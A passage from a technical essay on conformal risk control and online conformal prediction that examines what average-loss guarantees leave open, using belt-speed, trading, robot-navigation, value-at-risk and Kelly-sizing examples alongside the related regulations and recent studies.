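A factory can guard against a silent sensor by counting a missing signal as a total failure, which stops a belt running at quarter speed within three minutes. The rule then needs an exception for stopped belts, because otherwise λ would keep falling forever. Wang and Simeone's method has a similar exception. When a prediction set includes every possible outcome, the program records a loss of zero without waiting for feedback. The best protection against a sensor that reports false successes is to regularly check randomly chosen items by hand, which shows what share of failures the sensor misses. The engineer can then scale up the recorded losses accordingly.

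### Limits outside the learned model

Both the trading rules and the machinery rules require limits that work whatever the learned model does, but these are not always the limits the theorem assumes.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of 2010 applies to brokers who send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be errors because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control these checks directly, so a customer's trading program cannot switch them off. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million.

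Since January 2018, a European Union regulation that supplements the MiFID II directive has required firms engaged in algorithmic trading to limit the price, value and number of their orders, and to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. A kill function would help against a runaway router, but it does not sell shares the firm already owns, so it would not reduce a program's loss from an overnight price gap. The firm, its broker or its lender has to set the limit on position size.

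ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 edition, incorporates the earlier technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, including speed-and-separation monitoring and limits on contact force. The force limits matter because a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped. The standard is voluntary, but customers and authorities often use it as the benchmark.

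The EU Machinery Regulation is binding, but it applies only from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive. Under the new regulation, a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act outside its defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess any component that uses such learning to perform a safety function. A conformal controller that only sets the belt speed, while a conventional protective stop keeps people safe, probably doesn't count. A manufacturer who relied on the controller to keep people safe might need that assessment, and would have to justify using a controller that slows the robot only after something has gone wrong.

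## What a bound on the average leaves open

Even when every condition of the theorem holds, a limit on the average does not restrict when the losses occur or which decisions cause them. Most of the loss can fall within a short crisis or come from one kind of decision.

### Boldness builds up in quiet times

The conformal controller raises λ after every step with little loss, so it allows the most risk at the end of a long quiet spell. Suppose a belt carries rigid boxes, and only 2% of grasps fail even at full speed. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, λ rises by 0.003 a minute. The belt reaches full speed at λ = 1, but λ keeps growing and reaches 31 after a week (about 10,000 minutes). Then slippery bags arrive, and 30% of grasps fail at any speed. λ now falls by 0.025 a minute, but the belt stays at full speed until λ is back at 1, which takes 1,200 minutes,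 or 20 hours. The average loss over the whole run is (10,000 × 2% + 1,200 × 30%)/11,200 = 5%, which meets the target.

The build-up is smaller for the simulated trader, because her losses grow with λ and limit how far it rises. At the usual volatility of 20% a year, λ settles at 0.075 for a trader without skill. If volatility stays at 10% for a year or two, λ rises towards 0.15. If volatility then jumps to 60%, she at first loses money at a rate of about 150% of capital a year, six times her limit. λ then has to fall from 0.15 to 0.025, which, with a step size of 1, costs her 12.5% of capital on top of the allowance, most of it within ten weeks.

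The problem is worse for strategies with rare but large losses. A program that sells insurance against market falls collects small premiums for years and then makes one huge payment. Its gross loss is zero in the quiet years, so the controller keeps letting it sell more insurance until the market crashes.

The theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues covers only periods that begin with the first step, but the same proof works for any $n$ steps in a row. Adding up the updates from step $s$ onwards gives

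$$\frac{\ell_s+\dots+\ell_{s+n-1}}{n}=\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_s-\lambda_{s+n}}{\eta n}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_s-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because λ never drops below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-K\eta$. It differs from the original bound only in replacing $\lambda_1$ with $\lambda_s$, the setting at the start of the period. For the 20 hours of slippery bags, $\lambda_s$ is 31 and the bound is 5% + 311/1,200 = 30.9%, just above the actual average of 30%. Without a ceiling on $\lambda_s$, no fixed limit applies to every period of a given length.

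### Capping the control setting

The remedy is to stop λ from rising above a chosen value $\lambda_{\max}$:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\big(\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-\ell_t)\big).$$

This keeps the original guarantee, provided that the cap is no lower than the safe setting. The cap can only make the next setting smaller than the uncapped rule would, so the equality above becomes an inequality in the right direction:

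$$\frac{\ell_s+\dots+\ell_{s+n-1}}{n}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_s-\lambda_{s+n}}{\eta n}.$$

The lowest possible value of λ is also unchanged. The proof of that limit looks only at steps where λ is below the safe setting, and there the cap has no effect. (A floor is different. Resetting λ to 0 whenever it goes negative erases past losses, whereas a cap only erases unused allowance.)

Since $\lambda_s$ can no longer exceed the cap, every period of $n$ steps has the same limit:

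$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{n}.$$

For the belt, with a cap of 1, a safe setting of 0, η = 0.1, K = 1 and ε = 0.05, the numerator is 11. The average loss is at most 6.1% over any 1,000 minutes, 16% over any 100 and 23% over any 60, but the bound is uninformative over ten minutes. When the slippery bags arrive, the capped belt starts to slow in the first minute and stops after 40 minutes, instead of running at full speed for 20 hours.

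Capping the setting at full speed has little downside for the factory, because the belt could not use a higher setting. But the capped controller slows the belt after isolated bad minutes that would not have made an uncapped one do so, and its long-run average may end well below 5%.

The trader faces a harder choice. With a cap of 0.1, a step size of 1 and at most 2% lost in an hour, she can lose no more than 2.1% + 10% + 2%, or about 14%, in any month. But she can trade in at most about a tenth of hours when markets are calm and her forecasts are good. Raising the step size to 10 lowers the monthly loss limit to about 5% but makes λ swing much more.

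### Bad trades among many safe hours

The average can also be low when one kind of decision often goes badly, if most other decisions are harmless. Suppose a trading program stays out of the market in 90% of its decisions, and half of its trades go badly. If staying out counts as harmless, only 5% of all its decisions go badly.

| Action | Hours | Bad results | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 900 | 0 | 0% |
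| Buy | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Short-sell | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The program has a 5% error rate, although every one of its short sales failed. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, give the example of a medical policy that is safe on average but not when it recommends surgery. They propose a guarantee for each action separately. The program attaches a promised minimum to each decision, and the result must reach that minimum with high probability whichever action the program chose:

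$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{result}\ge\text{promised minimum}\;\big|\;\text{action }a\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

A trader needs such a minimum because even good hourly forecasts get the direction wrong in nearly half of all hours, so a claim that a trade will make money would fail far too often. The weaker claim that it will lose no more than 0.78% holds about 95% of the time for an unskilled trader in the simulated stock.

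This is difficult because the groups aren't fixed in advance. If the program becomes more cautious about short sales, it makes fewer of them, and the remaining ones may have a different error rate. Zhu and colleagues therefore give each action its own threshold and calibrate all the thresholds together. For each possible outcome of a new case, they add the case to the past data as if that outcome had occurred, then recalibrate. The outcomes that fit the recalibrated thresholds form the prediction set, and the program picks the action with the best worst-case result in that set.

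The guarantee holds for any number of past cases, but it requires exchangeable data and a finite list of actions. It would suit a robot that chooses among three grips better than a belt whose speed varies continuously, although an engineer could restrict the belt to a few speeds. Exchangeability, the main assumption, fails in a market where turbulent hours cluster.

Calibrating a rare action also takes many past cases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that the coverage for an action exceeds its target by at most $K/((n+1)p)$, where $K$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the number of past cases and $p$ is how often the program chooses that action. With three actions, 1,000 past cases and an action that the program chooses 2% of the time, the bound is 15 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed a 95% target by more than 5 points anyway, so the bound doesn't rule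 out extreme caution about that action.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with four diagnoses and four possible actions, and on film recommendations. On the X-rays, with a 5% error target, theirs was the only method that met the target for every action. It chose quarantine in 2.7% of cases, while the other methods never chose it. Its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of the closest competitor, with an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses compared with 3.25, so both methods ruled out very little.

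For a trader, a simpler option is to run a separate conformal controller for each action. One λ governs purchases and changes only after a purchase, and another does the same for short sales. The original proof then applies to each action without assuming exchangeability. The drawback is that once the λ for short sales reaches the level at which they stop, nothing raises it again. The same problem arises when a factory updates after every grasp.

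### Meeting the average with useless decisions

A rule can even meet its target without using any information. To get 90% coverage, a program could output the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity nine times, then an empty set, and repeat this forever. Nine in ten of these sets would contain the outcome, but none would help anyone make a decision.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) proves that such a rule exists for any target miss rate up to one half, and that its error at individual steps never shrinks. The paper distinguishes the gap between average coverage and the target from the average of the gaps at each step. In the example, average coverage is exactly the 90% target, so the first measure is zero. But the chance of covering the outcome is 100% in nine of every ten steps, a gap of 10 points, and 0% in the tenth,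 a gap of 90 points. The average of these gaps is 18 points, however long the program runs.

A similar trick works for the belt. In the simulation of Lekeufack and colleagues, 20% of grasps fail at full speed, so a belt that runs at full speed every fourth minute and stands still otherwise has an average loss of 5%. It averages two good grasps a minute, compared with 4.75 at a steady quarter speed. A conformal controller with a very large step size can behave similarly.

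Liang and colleagues propose to judge a method by the average of the gaps instead. Their method recalculates its threshold from recent data at longer and longer intervals, as long as the number of misses looks consistent with chance. When a recent stretch has too many or too few misses, the method goes back to short intervals. If the distribution changes abruptly $N$ times in $T$ steps, the sum of the gaps grows roughly like $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, and they prove that no method of the same type can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, three changes in 10,000 steps give a sum of 200, or an average gap of two percentage points.

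The result assumes that the data points are independent, though their distribution may change. The constants are also large. With the theorem's alarm thresholds and a 90% target, even an unbroken run of misses would take thousands of steps to set off the alarm. A user would have to choose more sensitive thresholds, which the proof does not cover.

### The price of a tight average

Keeping the average very close to its target can make individual decisions worse. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out how much worse when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. They compare each method with an ideal one that knows this distribution and has exactly the right coverage at every step, and count the steps at which only one of the two methods' prediction sets contains the outcome.

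Even the ideal method will, by chance, miss more often in some stretches than in others. Over 10,000 forecasts with 90% coverage, its number of misses typically differs from the expected 1,000 by about 30. A method guaranteed to stay within 10 of 1,000 misses must sometimes depart from the ideal sets just to correct for bad luck.

Gui and colleagues describe the tightness of the guarantee by a number β between 0 and 1. The average miss rate must stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of its target on every possible sequence of data. The best achievable number of disagreements after $T$ steps then grows like

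$$T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}.$$

Every method has to learn the distribution from data, which alone causes about $\sqrt{T}$ disagreements. A guarantee with β up to 1/2 therefore doesn't increase the growth rate, but a tighter one, with β above 1/2, does. At β = 1, which corresponds to ACI with a fixed step size, the disagreements grow in proportion to $T$, even if the market or factory never changes.

ACI with shrinking steps produces more disagreements than necessary. For β = 1/2, they grow like $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$, which after 10,000 steps means 1,000 instead of 100, again leaving out constants. Gui and colleagues achieve the lower rate with a simple correction to ordinary conformal prediction. When one more miss would break the limit, their program issues a set containing every possible outcome, and when one more hit would break it, it issues an empty set. In their simulation with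 β = 0.3, these interventions had almost no effect over 250,000 steps.

The best known method thus uses the same useless sets as the trick above, but only when necessary. The bound on the long-run average holds for any data, but the results about cost assume independent data, an error measure that stays the same, and no ties between errors. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

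This penalty may not apply to the conformal controller's theorem, because the theorem limits only how far losses can exceed the target. Gui and colleagues also consider separate limits on too many and too few misses, and the looser limit determines the size of the penalty. A method that only has to avoid too many misses can aim slightly below its target and build up a reserve against bad luck. The conformal controller with a fixed step size doesn't build up a reserve this way, because it uses up any reserve by making bolder decisions.

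### Close calls in the plaza

In the pedestrian simulation of Lekeufack and colleagues, average distance was a poor guide to single encounters. With a target of two metres on average, the conformal controller was about 29% faster than ACI, but one of its four runs included a collision, and in that run the robot came within 0.61 metres of someone. An ACI run with a closest approach of 0.80 metres also counted as a collision, so the collision threshold was at least that distance. The closest approach in the controller's collision-free runs was 1.12 metres, at most about 30 centimetres beyond the threshold.

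None of this conflicts with the bound. An average distance of two metres allows the robot to spend one second in contact with a person for every second it spends four metres away. The robot's actual average was between 3.3 and 4.0 metres in all four runs, including the one with the collision.

A simpler planner that ignored pedestrians met the two-metre target for average distance, even though it came within 16 centimetres of someone. Its average distance was 4.06 metres, more than in any of the conformal controller's runs, and it crossed in 8.6 seconds. Another simple planner, designed to be very cautious, never came closer than 2.27 metres but also never reached the goal.

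The bound on the average therefore can't explain why three of the controller's runs were safe. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute this to the larger step sizes, which let the robot respond quickly when someone came near. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one run per step size.

ACI's problem in this test resembles the trick with useless sets. Its target miss rate was 1%. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting setting of 0.01, a single miss lowers the setting to −0.089. The prediction set then contains every possible position for the next 89 steps, so the robot has to stand still.

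A loss that fits the purpose better would be 1 whenever a person is closer than 1.7 metres and 0 otherwise, with a target of 5%. The collision-free runs would roughly have met this target, since the robot was within 1.7 metres of a person about 5% of the time. But the target would still allow any distance, including contact, during that 5% of the time.

### Why nobody promises more

The best argument for bounding only the average is that stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues write in their textbook that long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for when the data may be arbitrary.

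A user would like the stated coverage in every exact situation, such as a given forecast at a given hour with a given recent volatility. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when situations vary continuously, so that the same one never occurs twice, no useful method can provide this without assumptions beyond independent data from one distribution.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, a program has data from 1,000 past hours, and the exact situation $x$ has never occurred. The second is identical, except that each hour there is a one-in-a-million chance that $x$ occurs and the return is some fixed number $y$, say −40%. With probability at least 99.9%, the 1,000 past hours look the same in both worlds. In the second world, the program's interval for $x$ must contain −40% with probability at least 90%, because the return in situation $x$ is always −40%. Since the data are so rarely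 different, the interval must also contain −40% in the first world with probability at least 89.9%. The one-in-a-million chance can be made arbitrarily small, which raises this bound to 90%, and the same argument works for any other return.

The interval for any situation must therefore be infinitely long at least 90% of the time, so a trader who insisted on exact coverage in every situation would almost never trade. Ignoring the data and giving an infinite interval with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise would work at least as well.

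Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible. In their example, a doctor's predictions have 95% coverage on average but are always wrong for patients under 25. One could instead require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients, however the group is defined. Ordinary prediction sets with 99.5% coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.5% / 0.1 = 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For normally distributed errors, 99.5% intervals are about 43% wider than 95% intervals. Covering groups as small as 1% of patients in the same way would require 99.95% coverage.

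Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the user names the groups in advance, calibrating separately within each one gives the stated coverage in every group, as long as the data are exchangeable. A factory could do this for boxes, bags and bottles. For a 95% interval, each group needs at least 19 past cases of its own, because with fewer the interval is infinite.

The same idea works for the conformal controller without exchangeability, if the cautious setting takes effect at once. A trader could keep one λ for calm hours and another for turbulent ones, and update only the one she has just used, so that calm hours no longer add to her allowance for turbulent ones. Suppose 88 hours a year are turbulent, their λ starts at 0.1, the step size is 1 and she can lose at most 2% in an hour. Her gross loss in the turbulent hours of the first year is at most 1.2% + 10% + 2%, or about 13%. But the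 program has to detect turbulence before it trades, so the first hour of a crash will usually count as calm.

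## Evidence from market data: loss forecasts and position sizes

A market forecast's error rate can be close to its target over several years but far too high in turbulent months. The evidence comes from using conformal methods to correct value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts and to choose position sizes. Unlike the conformal controller, neither use directly limits the money lost.

### Value-at-risk limits and the Basel test

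A bank can control a trading desk by setting a dollar limit on its value at risk (VaR). Suppose the limit is $1 million a day at the 99% level. If the desk's model forecasts that its portfolio will lose more than 2% on only one day in a hundred, the desk can hold $50 million. If the forecast rises to 4%, the desk has to sell half. A forecast that is too low therefore lets the desk hold too large a portfolio, which does the most harm in a crisis.

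Regulators check these forecasts by counting exceedances. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* is part of the international standards that national regulators turn into rules for banks. It requires a bank to compare the 99% VaR forecast for its whole trading portfolio with the result on each of the last 250 trading days. The bank counts exceedances separately for its actual results and for hypothetical results, which assume it kept the previous evening's positions all day, and reports the larger number. A day without a forecast or a result also counts as an exceedance.

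An accurate model has an average of 2.5 exceedances in 250 days. With up to four, the bank is in the green zone, and the multiplier in its capital requirement is at its lowest value, 1.50. With five to nine, the bank is in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises with the count from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier is 2.00. In serious cases, the supervisor can forbid the bank to use its model. A single desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceedances in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

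The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the zone boundaries using the probability of each count. These probabilities give the following chances of falling in each zone.

| True exceedance rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

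A model that produces exceedances twice as often as it should is thus rated green 44% of the time. The Committee uses three zones because, it acknowledges, no single threshold would accept accurate models and also reject all inaccurate ones.

These probabilities assume that exceedances on different days are independent. In real markets they cluster, so very good and very bad years are both more common than the table implies. The count also doesn't reflect how large the losses were or when they happened. A bank with four exceedances is in the green zone whether they happen in one week or over a year. The capital requirement does depend on the size of losses, because another chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases it on expected shortfall (another name for CVaR).

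### Correcting a forecast with past errors

*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) compares several ways of correcting value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts for a broad index of American shares. Schmitt applied each correction to three base models and tested the forecasts over 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024, including the crash of early 2020.

*Historical simulation* is the slowest to react. It takes the forecast directly from the losses of the last 500 days. At the 99% level, the forecast is roughly the fifth-largest of those losses. One crash changes it very little, because the old fourth-largest loss becomes the fifth-largest.

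A *GARCH* model reacts much faster. It assumes that volatility changes from day to day and that a large surprise today makes tomorrow more volatile:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,e_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the volatility forecast for day $t$, $e_t$ is the surprise (the difference between that day's return and its average), and ω, $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from past data. Suppose that, measured in per cent, ω = 0.02, $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.88, and that volatility is at its usual level of 1% a day. If the market unexpectedly falls by 5%, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.88 × 1 = 3.4, so the volatility forecast jumps to 1.84%. With normally distributed returns, the 99% VaR rises from 2.3% to 4.3% overnight. If nothing more happens, it then declines slowly. (Schmitt's version uses a distribution with fatter tails.)

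The third base model is a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It forecasts the VaR from recent returns, volatility and daily price ranges.

Without any correction, all three exceedance rates were above the 1% target, at 1.83% for historical simulation, 1.94% for GARCH and 4.05% for the decision trees.

Schmitt's own method, *regime-weighted calibration*, adds a buffer to each forecast, calculated from past errors. The error on a past day is the loss minus the VaR forecast. If the forecast was 2.5% and the portfolio lost 3%, the error is +0.5 percentage points. If the portfolio gained 1%, the error is −3.5 points. The method then gives each past day $i$ a weight that depends on how recent it is and how much market conditions then resembled those of today, day $t$:

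$$w_i=e^{-\theta(t-i)}\times e^{-d_i^2/(2h^2)}.$$

The constant θ determines how quickly old days lose weight. The distance $d_i$ measures, in standard deviations, how much market conditions on a past day differed from today's, based on volatility over the previous 21 days and the average size of daily moves over the previous five. The constant $h$ determines how quickly weight falls as this distance grows. With θ = 0.005 and $h$ = 1, a day 500 trading days ago with the same conditions as today has a weight of 0.08. A day 100 trading days ago has the same weight if its conditions were two standard deviations from today's. In a crisis, a day from an earlier crisis two years ago can therefore count as much as a calm day five months ago.

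Next, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches slightly more than 99% of the total. The error at that point becomes the buffer. If too few past days resemble today, the method weights the errors only by recency. Schmitt also tests this simpler version, called *time-weighted calibration*, on all days.

The exact share is 99% × (1 + 1/$W$), capped at 100%, where $W$ is the sum of the weights. It is 99.7% when $W$ = 150 and 100% when $W$ is 99 or less, in which case the buffer equals the largest error in the whole window. If the weights decay quickly, $W$ is small and the forecasts become very cautious. When Schmitt raised θ from 0.002 to 0.01 for historical simulation, the exceedance rate fell to 0.29%, but the average VaR forecast rose to 7.44% of the portfolio's value.

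### Exceedances on the most volatile days

ACI needs no measure of market conditions because it raises the forecast after an exceedance and lowers it slightly after each day without one. Schmitt divided the test days into fifths by recent volatility and counted the exceedances in each. The main results at the 1% target are below.

| Base model and correction | All days | Calmest fifth | Most volatile fifth | Average VaR forecast |
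|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, ACI | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| Historical simulation, time weighting | 0.86% | 0.85% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| Historical simulation, regime weighting | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% | 5.21% |
| GARCH, ACI | 1.14% | 2.85% | 0.29% | 3.30% |
| GARCH, time weighting | 0.86% | 2.28% | 0.57% | 3.25% |
| GARCH, regime weighting | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.57% | 3.81% |
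| Decision trees, ACI | 1.14% | 1.71% | 1.14% | 3.79% |
| Decision trees, time weighting | 0.91% | 1.42% | 1.14% | 3.75% |
| Decision trees, regime weighting | 0.80% | 1.14% | 1.14% | 3.13% |

With historical simulation, ACI's exceedance rate in the most volatile fifth was more than twice the target, while the rate with regime weighting stayed below the target. A bank with an exceedance rate of 2.29% over a whole year would average almost six exceedances, enough to put it in the amber zone. Schmitt explains that feedback methods raise the forecast only after a series of exceedances, so some occur every time the market changes from calm to turbulent. Regime weighting raises the forecast as soon as the measures of market conditions move. However, its average VaR forecast was 14% higher than ACI's, which means a smaller portfolio under the same limit.

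The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each fifth contains about 350 days, and the comparison in the most volatile fifth is between eight exceedances for ACI and three for regime weighting over seven years. Regime weighting also had fewer exceedances overall (11, compared with 26 for ACI), so some of its advantage comes from higher forecasts. The share of exceedances that fell in the most volatile fifth was similar for both methods, at 3 of 11 for regime weighting and 8 of 26 for ACI. The difference is clearer when the two most volatile fifths are combined, with 4 of 11 for regime weighting and 16 of 26 for ACI.

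Schmitt repeated the test on sixteen portfolios of American shares, grouped by industry or by company size and valuation, without retuning the methods. With historical simulation, the average rate in the most volatile fifth was 1.64% for ACI and 0.82% for regime weighting. This supports the result for the index, although the sixteen tests are not independent because the portfolios mostly fall together in a crash. With a target of 2.5% instead of 1%, the advantage nearly disappeared. ACI's rate in the most volatile fifth was 2.05%, already under the target. Regime weighting reduced it only to 1.91%, with an average VaR forecast 29% higher. A plausible reason for the difference between the two targets is that losses beyond the 99% level are too rare for a feedback method to learn much from them.

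Conformal PID control, which reacts to accumulated errors as well as the latest one, performed better than ACI in this test. It had six exceedances in the index's most volatile fifth, compared with eight for ACI, and its average VaR forecast was only 3.65%.

Replacing the base model helped more than any of these corrections. With GARCH, ACI had a single exceedance in the most volatile fifth, and its average VaR forecast was 3.30%, compared with 5.21% for regime weighting with historical simulation. At these averages, a desk with a $1 million limit could hold about $30 million instead of $19 million. GARCH also improved results on the *dynamic quantile test*, which checks whether earlier information could have predicted the exceedances. On the index at the 1% target, every correction failed this test with historical simulation, but ACI and both weighting methods passed with GARCH. Adding a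 buffer can correct the number of exceedances, but it does little about their clustering if the base model adapts slowly.

Even with GARCH, the exceedances were unevenly distributed. Half of ACI's 20 exceedances fell in the calmest fifth of days, where its exceedance rate was 2.85%. These are probably less serious, because VaR forecasts are lower in calm markets and so a smaller loss can exceed them, but they count fully in the Basel test.

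With the decision trees, regime weighting and ACI had the same rate in the most volatile fifth, but regime weighting's average VaR forecast was 17% lower. The best correction therefore depends on what the base model already captures.

### Which guarantee each method has

ACI's long-run guarantee holds for any returns, but it does not cover the volatile days separately. Over a few years, it also allows more exceedances than the target implies, up to 11 more with a starting setting of 1% and a step size of 0.001. In Schmitt's test with historical simulation, ACI had eight or nine more. The guarantee also requires an unlimited VaR forecast whenever the setting falls below zero, which no bank could use.

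Regime weighting has a different guarantee, which applies to each day given the market conditions so far:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{exceedance})\le\alpha+2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W+1}\,D_i.$$

Here α is the target rate, and $D_i$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the forecast-error distributions for day $i$ and today give to the same event. If the target is 1% and these gaps average one percentage point, the bound is 1% + 2 × 1% = 3%, three times the target. Nobody can observe the gaps, so the formula is mainly useful for explaining why recent and similar days should have more weight. It assumes that the errors on different days are independent once the market conditions are known.

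The extra term does not shrink over time, so regime weighting has no long-run guarantee. Schmitt acknowledges this and recommends feedback methods to users who need such a guarantee. With historical simulation and with GARCH, ACI's overall rate on the sixteen portfolios was closer to 1% than regime weighting's. With the decision trees, the two rates were equally close.

### Unreliable signals and lopsided errors

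A method that relies on market conditions can fail if it measures them wrongly. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, tested this with 10,380 daily forecasts for six exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) holding shares, gold or government bonds. Losses were meant to exceed the forecast on 5% of days. A day counted as stressed if option prices implied unusually high volatility and the fund was well below its recent peak.

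Historical simulation's overall exceedance rate of 5.98% looked acceptable, but the rate on stressed days was 17.17%. Adding a buffer that did not depend on volatility reduced the stressed-day rate to 7.83%, and a buffer proportional to a volatility signal reduced it to 6.22%. Zhong then simulated a faulty signal at only 40% of its normal value in stressed markets. The rate with the proportional buffer rose to 8.73%, above the 7.83% for the other buffer. Intermediate buffers depend only partly on the signal, and Zhong suggests choosing among them according to how much the user trusts it.

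GARCH doesn't always solve the problem. Zhong's GARCH model had a rate of 4.72% overall but 14.46% on stressed days. One possible reason is its shorter training window, which was about two years compared with Schmitt's ten. The two studies also use different targets and definitions of stress, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Another problem arises when a program takes its VaR forecast from the lower end of an ordinary two-sided interval. A 90% interval should miss 10% of returns, but the misses need not split evenly between large losses and large gains. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in which large losses are more common than large gains. The 90% interval covered 90.5% of outcomes, but nearly all the misses were large losses, so returns fell below the interval almost twice as often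 as the intended 5%.

They found a milder form of the same pattern in three exchange-traded funds, including one that tracks the S&P 500. Two-sided intervals missed too many losses and too few gains, even with a version of ACI that adjusts its own step size. They propose calibrating the lower and upper ends separately, which brought the rate of missed losses closest to its target in the three funds and made the intervals slightly wider.

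### Kelly sizing with prediction intervals

A prediction interval can also determine how much to invest. Ryan (2026), in *Conformal Kelly*, tested this with the *Kelly rule* of 1956, which chooses the position that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a trader invests a multiple $f$ of her wealth in an asset with average return μ and volatility σ, her wealth grows at a rate of approximately

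$$g(f)=f\mu-\tfrac12 f^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is her average return, and the second is how much volatility reduces her growth. For example, a loss of 50% followed by a gain of 50% leaves her with 75% of her money. Growth is highest at $f=\mu/\sigma^2$. For a stock with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, this is 0.08/0.04 = 2, which means borrowing as much as she owns and investing it all. Her wealth then grows by 8% a year, compared with 6% if she doesn't borrow.

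The Kelly rule is very sensitive to errors in estimating volatility. If an investor believes volatility is 14.1% when it is actually 20%, she will invest four times her wealth under the formula, and her growth rate will fall to zero. Many investors therefore use only a fraction of the Kelly position.

Ryan replaced σ with a number calculated from the width of a conformal interval. For each of eight exchange-traded funds, four holding shares and four holding commodities, a simple model forecast the return over the next 21 trading days. The interval around each forecast was meant to contain 75% of outcomes, and the program set its width mainly from the last 500 known forecast errors. The program then invested 15% of the Kelly amount, capped at 0.75 times the account in any one fund and 2 times the account in total.

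These caps had a large effect. During development, the typical forecast for the S&P 500 fund was 0.71%, and the interval extended 3.65% to each side. Ryan's formula converts that width into a volatility of 2.85%, which gives a full Kelly position of 8.7 times the account. Fifteen per cent of that is 1.3 times the account, far above the cap of 0.75.

An AI agent tried about 200 versions of the program on data from 2016 to 2021. Before looking at later data, Ryan registered two final versions, nine portfolios for comparison and the conclusions that each possible result would justify. He then ran the test once on 683 trading days from January 2022 to September 2024. The project's records are private, so outsiders can check the order of these events only by asking him for the records. The results include trading costs of 0.05% of the value traded but no interest on borrowed money.

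| Portfolio | Growth per year | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly rule | 8.5% | 0.45 | 36.6% |
| Kelly rule with drawdown control | 7.0% | 0.42 | 31.7% |
| Eight funds in equal parts | 9.5% | 0.71 | 18.8% |
| Eight funds, twice the investment | 16.8% | 0.71 | 35.3% |
| Four share funds, twice the investment | 10.8% | 0.48 | 46.2% |

The two versions of the Kelly rule ranked lowest of the eleven portfolios on both the *Sharpe ratio* (average return divided by its volatility) and average return divided by largest drawdown. The main version had grown by 28.5% a year during development. Coverage was 74.5%, close to the target of 75%.

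The ranking is uncertain because 2.7 years is a short period. Ryan estimates that the main version's annual growth was 8.3 percentage points below that of the equal-parts portfolio with twice the investment, with a 95% interval from 30 points below to 11 points above. He calculates that most of the decline since development came from weaker markets. Even so, the test results don't support using the rule. With 4% interest on borrowed money, its growth falls to about 4.7% a year, and Ryan doesn't recommend trading it.

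### The coverage failure of 2022

The good overall coverage hid two large errors. The intervals contained only 59.2% of outcomes in 2022 and 84.2% afterwards. The entire loss also occurred in 2022, when the account shrank by about 25%, and the account grew by about 68% over the rest of the test.

Ryan shows that narrow intervals can't be the main reason positions were too large. The cap on total investment limited positions on every trading day of 2022, reducing them from an average of 4.5 times the account to 2. Making the intervals about 1.39 times as wide, enough for 75% coverage, would have lowered the average before the cap only to about 2.3, still above the cap.

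A common cause fits the data at least as well. The volatility of the S&P 500 fund rose from 13% in 2021 to 24% in 2022 while share prices fell. Intervals based on the last 500 errors widened too slowly, and a portfolio mostly of shares lost money. When volatility fell again, the intervals narrowed too slowly. Narrow intervals may still have affected how the program divided its money among the funds, but Ryan could not test this without breaking the rules he had registered.

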